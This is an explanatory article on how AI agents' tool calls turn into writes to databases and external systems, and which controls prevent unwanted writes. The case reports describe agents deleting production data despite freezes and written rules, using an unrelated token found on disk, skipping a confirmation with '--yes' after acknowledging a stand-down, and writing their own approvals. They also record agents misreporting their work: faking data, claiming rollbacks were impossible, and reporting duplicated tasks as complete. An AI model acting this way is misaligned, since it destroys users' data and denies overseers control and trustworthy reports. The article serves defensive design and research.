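# Keeping AI agents from writing to databases, memory and external systems while they reason

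## How an agent's reasoning turns into a write

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next call. Some tools only fetch information, such as a search or a database query. Others change something, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or moving money. Both kinds of call usually take effect as soon as the model makes them, so the model may empty a database table based on a guess it would have dropped two steps later. Safeguards against this range from a sentence in the prompt to a database account without permission to write. Their strength varies enormously, depending mostly on whether they rely on the model to act correctly.

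### The agent loop

A language model produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". A program around it does the running. That program first sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, with a name, a description and a set of arguments for each. Then:

1. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments.
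2. The program reads the request and turns it into a real operation. This step is tool dispatch.
3. The operation executes: a query runs, a file changes, a message goes out.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which starts again at step 1.

The loop ends when the model returns a response with no tool calls. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes the same cycle. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, all in response to one question from a user.

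A customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that order 1042, worth $80, never arrived, and asks for a refund. The agent has tools to read the order, issue the refund, email the customer and save a note for future conversations. It reads the order and finds that the carrier last scanned the parcel nine days ago. It concludes that the parcel is lost and calls the refund tool. Before writing the email, it reads the order again, this time with the full history, and finds that a colleague shipped a replacement yesterday. The agent has already refunded the $80 by then, though a person might have made the same mistake in their head and corrected it before acting.

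Current models reason between tool calls as well as before them. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives a trace in which the model uses a calculator to multiply 150 units by $50, thinks about the answer, queries a database for average monthly revenue, and thinks again before replying. Both tools run before the model finishes reasoning. This is harmless with a calculator, but a refund tool called at the same point would move money while the model still had reasoning to do, even if nothing had malfunctioned.

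Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a ready-made helper that runs each tool when Claude calls it. Developers who need human approval or conditional execution have to write their own tool-calling loop.

### Side effects, commits and sinks

A side effect, or write, is any change a tool call makes that outlasts the call. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort tools into four classes. Pure tools compute an answer from their arguments alone, and read tools look at stored data without changing it. "Write" tools make changes that someone can correct later, and "destructive" tools make changes that nobody can take back. They separate the last two by consequence. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it can't be taken back because the recipient has read it. Under this scheme, reading order 1042 is a read, while the refund and the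 email are both destructive. The saved note would be an ordinary write, though notes cause other problems because the agent reads them back later.

The sink is the component that makes a change durable, which here is the order database, the payment service, the mail server or the store of notes. The commit is the moment when the change becomes durable or visible outside, so that nobody can simply discard it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the commit in almost the same way, as the point where an effect passes beyond what the agent's software can roll back automatically.

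The usual design has no checks between dispatch and commit, though these are separate events and a designer could put many checks between them. Chen and colleagues describe today's agent software as checking or approving a request, running it directly on the underlying system and loading the result into the agent's memory. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the programs that run the loop, which treat a tool's effect as final once the tool returns.

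Databases also tend to commit writes immediately. By default, PostgreSQL runs each statement in its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds, according to its manual page for *BEGIN*. A developer can instead open a transaction explicitly and decide later whether to keep the changes or roll them back, but a tool that just passes along one statement leaves no chance to do this. An email or a booking may be impossible to roll back. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that restoring an agent's earlier memory doesn't undo a message it has already sent.

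### Why looking must not change anything

Letting an agent read freely while restricting its writes works only if reading changes nothing. The underlying programming rule is command-query separation, which comes from Bertrand Meyer's book *Object Oriented Software Construction*. Under this rule, a method, meaning one callable operation in a program, should either return information (a query) or change state (a command), but not both. Fowler's *Command Query Separation* (2005) explains that programmers can then insert queries anywhere and reorder them with confidence, while commands need more care.

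An agent needs the freedom to read without consequences even more than a programmer does, because it explores. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) relies on this freedom in its design, where a cheap model runs ahead through long stretches of reads and a stronger model steps in only when the next action would change something. If a read turns out to be wrong, the system only has to discard it.

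Suppose the tool that reads order 1042 also marks the order as disputed. No rule that sorts tools into "reading" and "writing" can classify it correctly. A developer using such a rule must either allow the tool, so that every lookup marks the order as disputed, or forbid it, so that the agent cannot find out what happened to the parcel. A more careful model does not help, because it has no way to request the information without changing the order.

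Developers have sensible reasons to build tools that both read and write. OpenAI advises them to combine functions that always run in sequence, for example by moving the code that marks a location into the function that queries it. This saves a call and leaves the model with one less decision. But the combined function changes data while being named like a query, which makes it unsuitable for an agent that may call it while still deciding what to do.

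The rule has never been absolute. Fowler breaks it for the "pop" operation, which returns the top item of a stack and removes it, and he found that programming languages rarely enforce the distinction. The rule also covers only observable state, so a query may fill a hidden cache. Similarly, PostgreSQL's read-only mode allows writes to temporary tables and, according to the manual page for *SET TRANSACTION*, "does not prevent all writes to disk". A ban on changing any byte would therefore rule out most useful reads. For an agent, it is sensible to count a change as a write only if people, other programs or the agent itself will later rely on it.

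### Routes from reasoning to a write

There are six main routes.

- A query tool contains a hidden write, so that looking something up also changes something.
- A general tool, such as a shell or a raw SQL connection, takes reads and writes through the same opening, and only the text of the command separates them.
- A credential lies within reach, say a payment key in a configuration file, and the agent writes with it instead of going through the proper tool.
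- The agent retries a step that seemed to fail, or its software replays one after a pause, and the write happens twice.
- The agent drops a plan after some of the plan's calls have already run.
- The software saves parts of a conversation to memory automatically, without any request from the model.

An agent can trigger a hidden write even when no attacker is involved. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that developers publish through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Its opening example is a weather lookup whose code also stores the city in a usage history and updates the user's profile. The model cannot detect these writes because it chooses tools from their descriptions and cannot inspect the code. The paper's automated checker found that description and code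 disagreed in 9.93% of 19,200 tools. The rate of hidden writes must be lower, because this figure covers every kind of mismatch, and the most common kind is a description that overstates what the tool does.

There is better data on retries. When a write times out, the request or the reply may have been lost. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 episodes in a sandbox of simulated services, with faults such as timeouts at chosen points. Frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes when they could check at once whether it had gone through. If the first request was still in transit, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes, because they checked, found nothing, and sent it again.

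Li also proves that no amount of checking can guarantee that a write happens exactly once unless the maximum delay is known. Until a late request lands, it looks the same as a lost one, so an agent that resends lost requests will also resend late ones and create duplicates. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so the agents' reports did not help find the damage.

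Replays come from the software around the model. According to the documentation of LangChain, a framework for building agents, a workflow step that pauses for a human restarts from the beginning when it resumes, so any code before the pause runs again. A step that emails the customer and then pauses to ask a supervisor about order 1042 would email the customer twice.

To save time, some systems issue tool calls before the agent has settled on the branch that requires them, which is one source of abandoned plans. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) defines this practice by the risk that the agent later abandons the call. Mohammadi and colleagues observe that when parallel plans make real tool calls, the side effects of the rejected branches remain.

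*SPECMEM* (2026) uses simulated streams of 400 calls to test ways of limiting the harm from running tool calls early. Running only the calls that looked likely to be right reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. Refusing to run any unsafe tool early brought the harm to zero and still let about 214 safe calls per stream run early, but it delayed about 41 unsafe calls that would have been correct. The zero follows from the design, but the rule relies on each tool's declared label, so a weather lookup that quietly edits profiles would still run early if it were labeled safe.

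### Convention, structure and the ladder of controls

Safeguards against these routes are enforced either by convention or by structure. A convention works only if the model, a tool's author or a developer follows it. A structural safeguard works whatever the model outputs, because the means to make the write are absent or a separate component rejects it. The two can be distinguished by whether the write could still happen if the model produced the worst possible output. That output might result from a mistake, such as misreading a date, or from an attack, such as an instruction hidden in a customer's email.

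Here is the test on six common controls, in the case of order 1042.

| Control | What it does | Result under the worst output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Tells the model to read the full history before any refund | The refund goes through |
| Tool label | Marks the refund tool as destructive | The refund goes through, unless some other software acts on the label |
| Approval dialog | Holds the call until a supervisor clicks "approve" | The refund goes through if the supervisor clicks |
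| Dispatch check | Rejects refunds on orders with a replacement under way | The refund tool fails, but other paths to the payment service may be open |
| Database role | Lets the agent's account read orders but not change them | The order record is safe; payments and email are unaffected |
| Check at the sink | Makes the payment service reject second refunds and any above the price paid | No path gets past those limits, but a first refund of $80 does |

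The top two rungs, system prompt instructions and MCP's labels, are conventions. Kovalenko and Redchych instructed a small open model in its system prompt to confirm before any irreversible action. Before further training, the model still made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends in one set of test tasks. The MCP specification defines the protocol's labels as advisory hints.

When the surrounding program imposes an approval dialog, the structure of the system prevents the model from skipping the pause. The person who then decides may still be reading the model's own account of why the refund is justified. If the model chooses when to ask for approval, even the pause depends on the model following a convention.

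A dispatch check is ordinary code, so the model cannot argue its way past it, but the check is structural only if every write passes through it. This condition, called mediation, often fails. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment with limits on files and network access, but tools from MCP servers fall outside it and, in Bolin's words, "are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails". Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished before the developer's program receives the response and could check them. Mohammadi and colleagues list mediation of every call that has an effect as the first assumption behind their system's guarantees. Mediation depends on the whole deployment, so nobody can confirm it by reading the check's code, and it fails if, for example, the shell can open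 a file containing a payment key.

PostgreSQL lets a developer make read-only the default for a session, but according to its manual, an individual transaction can override that default. An agent that writes its own SQL can therefore switch the protection off in one line. Using a database role that was never granted write permission prevents writes, provided that the agent cannot switch to another role.

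Some restrictions on a tool are easy to add. OpenAI's guide suggests that when the program already knows which order is in question, the refund tool should take no arguments and the code should fill in the order number. The guide suggests this to reduce the model's work, but it also prevents the model from refunding a different order through that tool. The model could still refund the right order too early.

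An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and apply it only once. In Li's experiments, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every write accepted such a key. The service's part was structural, but attaching the key was a convention the agent had to follow, and every remaining duplicate came from an agent that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. Once separate software attached the keys, agents completed the task without duplicates in 99% of episodes.

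Moving a control closer to the sink closes off paths but usually gives the control less information. Chen and colleagues state formally that a mechanism receives only part of an agent's history, and that if a legitimate history and a harmful one look the same in that part, the mechanism cannot reliably decide which writes to allow. For example, the payment service receives the same request to refund $80 on order 1042 whether or not a replacement is on its way.

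## Case reports: agents that changed live systems against instructions

Two incidents often come up in discussions of agents making unwanted writes. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building apps by describing them in plain language, deleted a user's live data during a declared freeze on changes. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Both agents reportedly had written rules against acting without permission, but also had enough access to break them. These cases are better documented than most because the companies whose systems carried out the deletions confirmed the main facts.

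### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted his database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows the episode through his posts. On 18 July, before the deletion, he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports.

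A project file called replit.md told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a German news report on the case. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze". In practice the freeze was a request to the agent, although Fortune makes it sound like a platform feature by describing it as a protective measure intended to prevent any changes to production systems. When Lemkin tried to impose a freeze again on 20 July, he wrote that apps like Replit offered no way to enforce one, and that the agent had broken the new freeze within seconds.

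The app used the same database for preview, testing and production, so any database command the agent ran while developing the app reached the live records.

According to its later account, the agent saw that the database appeared empty and ran `npm run db:push` without permission. A script with that name usually makes the connected database match the table definitions in the code, which can involve dropping tables. The lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. If the database looked empty before the command, an earlier step may have removed the rows, or the agent may have misread a failed query. The published accounts do not establish which. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, which is the most important fact for design.

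The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but on 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack quotes Replit documentation according to which a rollback also reverses database changes, so the agent was wrong about how its platform worked. According to heise, the data was real but belonged to a demo app, and Lemkin put his loss at around 100 hours of work.

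Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improved rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users discuss the work without the agent changing the code. Replit acknowledged in its launch post for the separate databases, excerpted by PulseAugur, that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data. The separation is the most effective of these changes because it protects users who never think to switch modes.

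According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database directly and reads live data through a replica, a regularly updated copy that accepts no writes. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit still applies the agent's structural changes from the development database to production, including deleted columns and tables. It first flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. But if the agent renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, publishing deletes the data in that column.

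Users can also undo the separation. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "a little annoying" during active development and asks for the old way back. Another suggests giving the live app the address and password of the development database. Some older apps kept sharing databases because copying an app under the previous system also copied its database address. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the incident.

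### PocketOS, April 2026

The longest account of the PocketOS deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X on 25 April 2026, while his customers were still without their records. Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It needed a token, a string that authorises requests to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The volume belonged to the production environment, and deleting it took nine seconds.

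Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also dates it to 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, ABC News, 2026) implies that it happened on the 25th, and wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

It is less clear which instruction the agent broke. Crane takes the rules mainly from the agent's explanation, which he calls consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and his project's rules. The most specific rule in that explanation forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and a request to a hosting company to delete a volume is not a git command, so even a perfect filter for that rule would have allowed it. The agent also cited a rule never to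 guess, which covers the case, but no software could check whether the agent was guessing.

Crane created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could do anything else. He complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited authority. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, disputes this in part. Railway offers tokens restricted to one workspace or to one project and environment, but this one had access to the whole account, the widest option. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane is still partly right, because apart from a login scheme for third-party apps, nothing on Abdelwahab's list restricts what a token can do within its workspace or project. On that description, a token for managing production domains might still be able to delete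 the production database.

Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, but the programming interface that the agent called deleted volumes immediately. In the public support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletions through that interface were immediate and permanent and that the grace period applied only to the dashboard.

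The backups appeared to have been deleted along with the volume. Crane quotes a line in Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy he could restore himself was three months old. PocketOS ran on that copy while customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

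Railway then recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of hardware failure or disaster, and the agent's request had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the interface. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the whole wait was two days, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The recovery was partly luck, because Railway kept those copies for other emergencies and Crane could hardly have planned on them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover anything.

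Railway changed how deletion works within days. *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), a release note dated 1 May, announces that deletions through the programming interface now wait 48 hours too. Railway also delays deletion of the backups. The fix is structural, but it does not narrow the agent's access. An agent with the same token could still take a live database out of service, and the loss becomes permanent if nobody reacts within two days. Recovering the data may also take some knowledge. In a later support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried to recover a deleted volume by reattaching it, but this does not work while Railway has the volume frozen. The customer wrote off some development data.

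Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway, which is the mediation problem again. The PocketOS agent used a shell and a token stored on disk, and installing the MCP server would have removed neither.

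### A stand-down message the agent had acknowledged

The Replit and PocketOS incidents became public through posts by upset customers. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) is closer to an accident investigation, based on command logs, messages and configuration files from a university lab in Cincinnati. The lab ran six agents. The primary agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run any shell command. An oversight agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

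The head of the lab showed both agents a new command-line tool. The primary agent recommended "immediate installation", but the oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the security risks. The head agreed to wait. The oversight agent then told the primary agent in writing to stand down, and the primary agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later the head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool, for discussion, and asked for any insights from the day. The agent answered that the lab's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. The head replied "continué", which he habitually used to mean "go on". The agent announced that it would install the tool "with your approval" and ran the first command in the same turn. The log then shows this sequence:

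1. The installer asked for confirmation, which the agent could not give interactively, so the command aborted.
2. The agent ran it again with `--yes`, an option that skips the question. This installed 107 add-ons and overwrote the registry that listed the lab's own 17.
3. A login command failed because the program it called was missing.
4. The agent installed that program for the whole machine.
5. The login failed again, this time because it required another Google package.
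6. The agent tried to install that package with administrator rights. Its account had none, and the command failed.

The head noticed, asked what the agent was installing and told it to stop. It stopped twelve minutes after he had forwarded the thread.

Cuadros and Maiga argue that the agent had conflicting instructions and was not simply ignoring a clear order. Its guidelines told it to ask first about "anything you're uncertain about" but also to "be resourceful before asking". They contained no policy on installing software, and no code ranked one instruction above another, so the stand-down was one more piece of text among them. Cuadros and Maiga call the failure a "directive weighting error", in which a general instruction to be proactive outweighed a specific prohibition once the forwarded thread had made the tool look attractive. They use "ambient persuasion" for the wider situation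 in which ordinary content, written for human readers and with no attacker behind it, comes before an action that nobody authorised.

The description fits, but a single case cannot show that the thread caused anything. The agent was already aiming to install the tool before it saw the thread. Cuadros and Maiga accept that unsafe engineering explains much of the incident and that the model might have mishandled the conflict even without the thread. They note that the agent had previously run for about two weeks with the same shell access and made no comparable installation, but that is a short baseline. Cuadros built the system and took part in the events, which the paper declares as a competing interest.

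The next day the oversight agent found and removed the program installed machine-wide, but it missed the 107 add-ons and the damaged registry, which a fuller review found three days after the incident. The immediate fix was to add a "zero tolerance" policy on system modifications to the agent's configuration file. This was another written rule, although the study recommends constraints that software enforces. During the incident, only the lack of administrator rights stopped a command the agent was trying to complete.

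The agent also produced two explanations of the incident. Its first report, which was unprompted, described a technical failure in which the installation had not finished because a package was missing, and stated that the lab needed a better way to manage such packages. Later, in response to structured questions, it described a "catastrophic error" in which it had overridden a direct order. Cuadros and Maiga treat both explanations as generated text, shaped by how someone asked, and rely on the logs instead.

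The agents' famous "confessions" are not evidence of what led to their commands, because a model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer from the conversation in front of it. Crane presents the PocketOS agent's explanation as "the agent on the record", and newspapers quoted the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked". The Replit agent also misjudged the damage, rating its severity at 95 out of 100, as Tom's Hardware reported, and wrongly telling Lemkin that his data could not be recovered. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged its claims.

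### Reported deletions and attempts to count them

Later reports from 2026 rest on less evidence. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a Reddit post from July by a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live database and let it run commands on its own. The agent reportedly ran `prisma migrate diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison. The command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool wipes and rebuilds, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. The tool reset all 22 tables. The project was personal, and backups restored part of the data. If the account is right, the command made the kind of hidden write that makes tools hard to classify. The agent broke no reported prohibition, because the developer had reportedly allowed it to fix the database.

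In September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The source was a Reddit post that its author had since removed.

The October case may not involve an agent at all. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports both the claim and a denial from the broadcaster, TV4. TV4's programme director blamed a human factor and a backup that did not work, and said that no AI agent had acted independently. Landymore notes that this does not rule out AI involvement. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season*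 (2026) treats the cause as disputed. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reports the delay to 2027 along with TV4's explanation, and Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, sides with the broadcaster in its headline. Both sides have reasons to prefer their version, since a rogue agent makes a better news story and human error is easier for a broadcaster to explain than giving an agent access to the server.

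Incident databases include cases like these but do not always reflect later developments. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with a machine-written summary, lists "significant data loss" but does not mention that Railway recovered the data.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the largest collection, reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The security firm's researchers started with 7,246 public records from sources such as GitHub issues, news reports, research papers and developer threads, dated from September 2023 to May 2026. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses, of which 188 reached production systems. Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells Agent Guardian, a product it launched at the Black Hat security conference in 2026 to address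 it, according to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026).

Of the 7,246 complaints and reports collected, 188 (2.6%) passed one vendor's filter. This share is not the rate at which agents cause damage. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many times agents worked on live systems without incident, and people don't post about those runs. The collection does make it hard to dismiss the well-known incidents as isolated, but it can't be used to estimate whether a particular company's agent is likely to delete something this year.

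### The design mistakes behind the deletions

The cases are better evidence of what access the agents had than of how often such incidents happen or why the agents acted as they did. Railway confirms that the PocketOS agent's token worked and that the deletion was immediate, and Masad confirms that an agent in development could delete production data. These facts would be just as worrying if the agents had behaved well.

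The most common mistake is to prohibit an action only in text, as with Replit's freeze, the rules in Cursor's prompt and the lab's stand-down message. Crane said, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". These three failures show that agents sometimes break such rules, but experiments are needed to measure how often. Confirmation prompts have the same weakness if the agent can answer them itself, as it could in the lab by adding `--yes`.

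Lemkin's app used one database for both testing and production, and the developer in the July report connected an agent directly to the live database. In such setups, an ordinary experiment changes live data, so customers can lose records without the agent doing anything unusual. Separate environments prevent experiments from changing live data in this way, but they weren't enough for PocketOS. It had a staging environment and still lost its production database because one token worked in both.

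That token had two faults, and fixing either would probably have been enough. It had far broader permissions than managing domains required, and it was stored in a file the agent could read. Narrowing a token's permissions limits the damage once an agent finds it. But people forget what old tokens can do, and Crane did not know what this one could do even though he had created it. It is therefore better still to keep tokens out of the agent's reach, for instance by letting only a separate executor hold the credentials.

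The severity of each incident depended on the backups. Lemkin's data was recoverable because the agent's command did not reach the copies that the rollback used. PocketOS lost access to its recent backups in the same call that deleted its data, and for two days its business depended on a three-month-old copy. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot reach credentials that can delete it. The backup also has to restore properly, and the Swedish producers apparently found out too late that theirs did not.

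## Experiments on written prohibitions

In the controlled experiments published so far, agents follow a written rule most reliably when they have just read it and face a single request. They break the rule more often when the conversation is long, when software has summarised the conversation, or when they cannot finish the task without breaking the rule.

### Obedience in ordinary coding work

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) measured how often 12 coding agents follow the kinds of rules developers give them. Each of its 60 tasks comes with 25 to 35 rules, spread across the system prompt, project files, descriptions of tools and reusable skills, and the user's messages. The agents followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied, depending on the model.

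Some of this obedience is coincidental, because an agent told not to leave cache files behind might not have left any anyway. Huang and colleagues reran tasks without the rules to find out what agents do by default. Every model scored lower on rules that oppose the default behaviour, between 66.1% and 78.6%. These scores are the better measure for a prohibition on writing, because such a rule only matters when the agent would otherwise have written.

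In a separate pilot, nine older models received contradictory rules in two places. The models followed rules in system prompts, project files and user messages about equally often, rules in tool descriptions less often, and rules in skill descriptions least often. A tool's description is therefore a bad place for an important prohibition if anything else in the prompt might contradict it.

The percentages are rough. A language model helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts, and when a different model judged a sample of 116, the two agreed on only 62.1%. Many of the rules also concern format and workflow, and breaking those does little harm.

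### Prohibitions in long conversations

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests whether agents follow rules less reliably as a conversation grows, using 12 models and 4,416 trials. Each trial simulates a debugging session with tools that return canned data, so the agent can't change any real system. In the second turn, the agent reads a policy file with eight rules. Three require something in every reply, such as the incident number INC-08453, and five forbid something, such as bullet points or the word "however". At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial, a scripted user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks the reply against the rules.

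The trials have three arms:

- In the plain arm, the agent has only three basic tools.
- In the second arm, the software adds descriptions of 20 cloud infrastructure tools. These take up about 10,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models measure text.
- The third arm is a padding control. It adds 20 equally complicated descriptions of monitoring probes, which have nothing to do with cloud operations or security.

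If the padding did as much harm as the cloud tools, length alone would explain the effect.

In the best-known result, Mistral Large 3 in the plain arm obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time, so checking replies only for that number would not have revealed the violations.

But this result covers only one rule. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but it obeyed the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of trials at every depth. Qwen 3.5 included a required sign-off line in fewer than half of its plain trials, while obeying four of the five prohibitions at least 90% of the time. The contrast is therefore less clear in the paper's data than its title suggests. Huang and colleagues found almost no such contrast. Rules that forbid or cap something failed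 20.8% of the time, and rules that demand something failed 23.8%.

Not every model got worse at later turns. GPT-4.1 broke at least one rule in 10% of plain trials at turn 5 and 3% at turn 25. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in every trial at every depth, so this measure could not show a decline. Gemma 4 31B had only two violations in 363 trials. Gamage suggests that its training or architecture might explain this, or that the server might keep re-sending the system prompt. The last explanation seems unlikely, because the rules were in a file rather than in the system prompt.

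Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were tested with the padding control. The content of the cloud tool descriptions accounted for 62% of the extra failures in Gemini and 100% in Llama, although the neutral padding was slightly longer. Material related to the task apparently distracts a model more than length alone does. Mistral and Qwen were not tested with this control, so the cause of the steepest declines is still unknown. The models may be copying their own style, since a bullet list written at turn 10 is still in the conversation at turn 16.

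Compliance dropped below half at about turn 11 for Mistral and turn 7 for Qwen, and Gamage proposes restating the rules before that point. According to the paper's abstract, restating them restores compliance, but this was not tested in any of the three arms.

The main limit is that all eight rules concern formatting. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" and "never reveal credentials" are alike because both suppress something the model would otherwise do, but accepts that nobody has tested whether they decay at the same rate. The rates may differ because models use bullet points out of habit in almost any long reply, whereas deleting a table takes a specific tool call.

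### Rules lost in compaction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears the limit, the agent's software commonly has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. This process is called compaction. The model is usually told to summarise the state of the task and the next steps, so it can easily leave out a standing rule from the start of the session.

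Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what happens to "side constraints", meaning instructions from the user about how to do a task. They distinguish five types:

- Action constraints limit what the agent does, such as drafting emails but leaving the user to send them.
- Information constraints limit what it reveals or records, such as keeping the user's phone number out of every file.
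- Process constraints govern how it works, such as searching the web before each answer.
- Preference constraints choose between equally good options, such as metric and imperial units.
- Output constraints govern the form of the reply, such as bullet points only.

The test set has 15 constraints, three of each type. Each comes with a probe, a later request that tests whether the agent still follows the constraint. For the email constraint, the probe asks the agent to email someone, and sending the message is a violation. Forgetting a constraint is not always dangerous, since one action constraint tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and an agent that forgets it becomes more careful.

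Wang and colleagues stated a constraint once, at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, and checked whether it survived compaction. Compaction shortened the histories by a factor of 182 on average. The table gives the share of constraints that survived in three kinds of history.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, a trained filter that removes words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
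| Summary by Gemma-4-E4B | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Summary by Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

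Overall, the methods lost 83% of the constraints, and they lost process constraints most often. The chat column probably exaggerates the problem, because each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations, and a summary can hardly keep everything from all of them. GPT-5.4-mini also had longer histories and fewer trials than the others. Far more constraints survived when histories were shorter, with about 90% surviving at 10,000 tokens for tool use.

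A lost constraint does not always lead to a violation. Wang and colleagues also used 126 real constraints from GitHub issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. The model they probed still chose the compliant answer at least 80% of the time, presumably because many of these constraints matched what it would have done anyway.

The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to a real write. It follows a February 2026 report by Meta's director of AI alignment, whose agent had started deleting her email. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to go through 460 emails and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted user said something like "keep going", agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the compaction summary. The 100 sessions continue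 from only 20 summaries, so the effective sample is smaller than 100.

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

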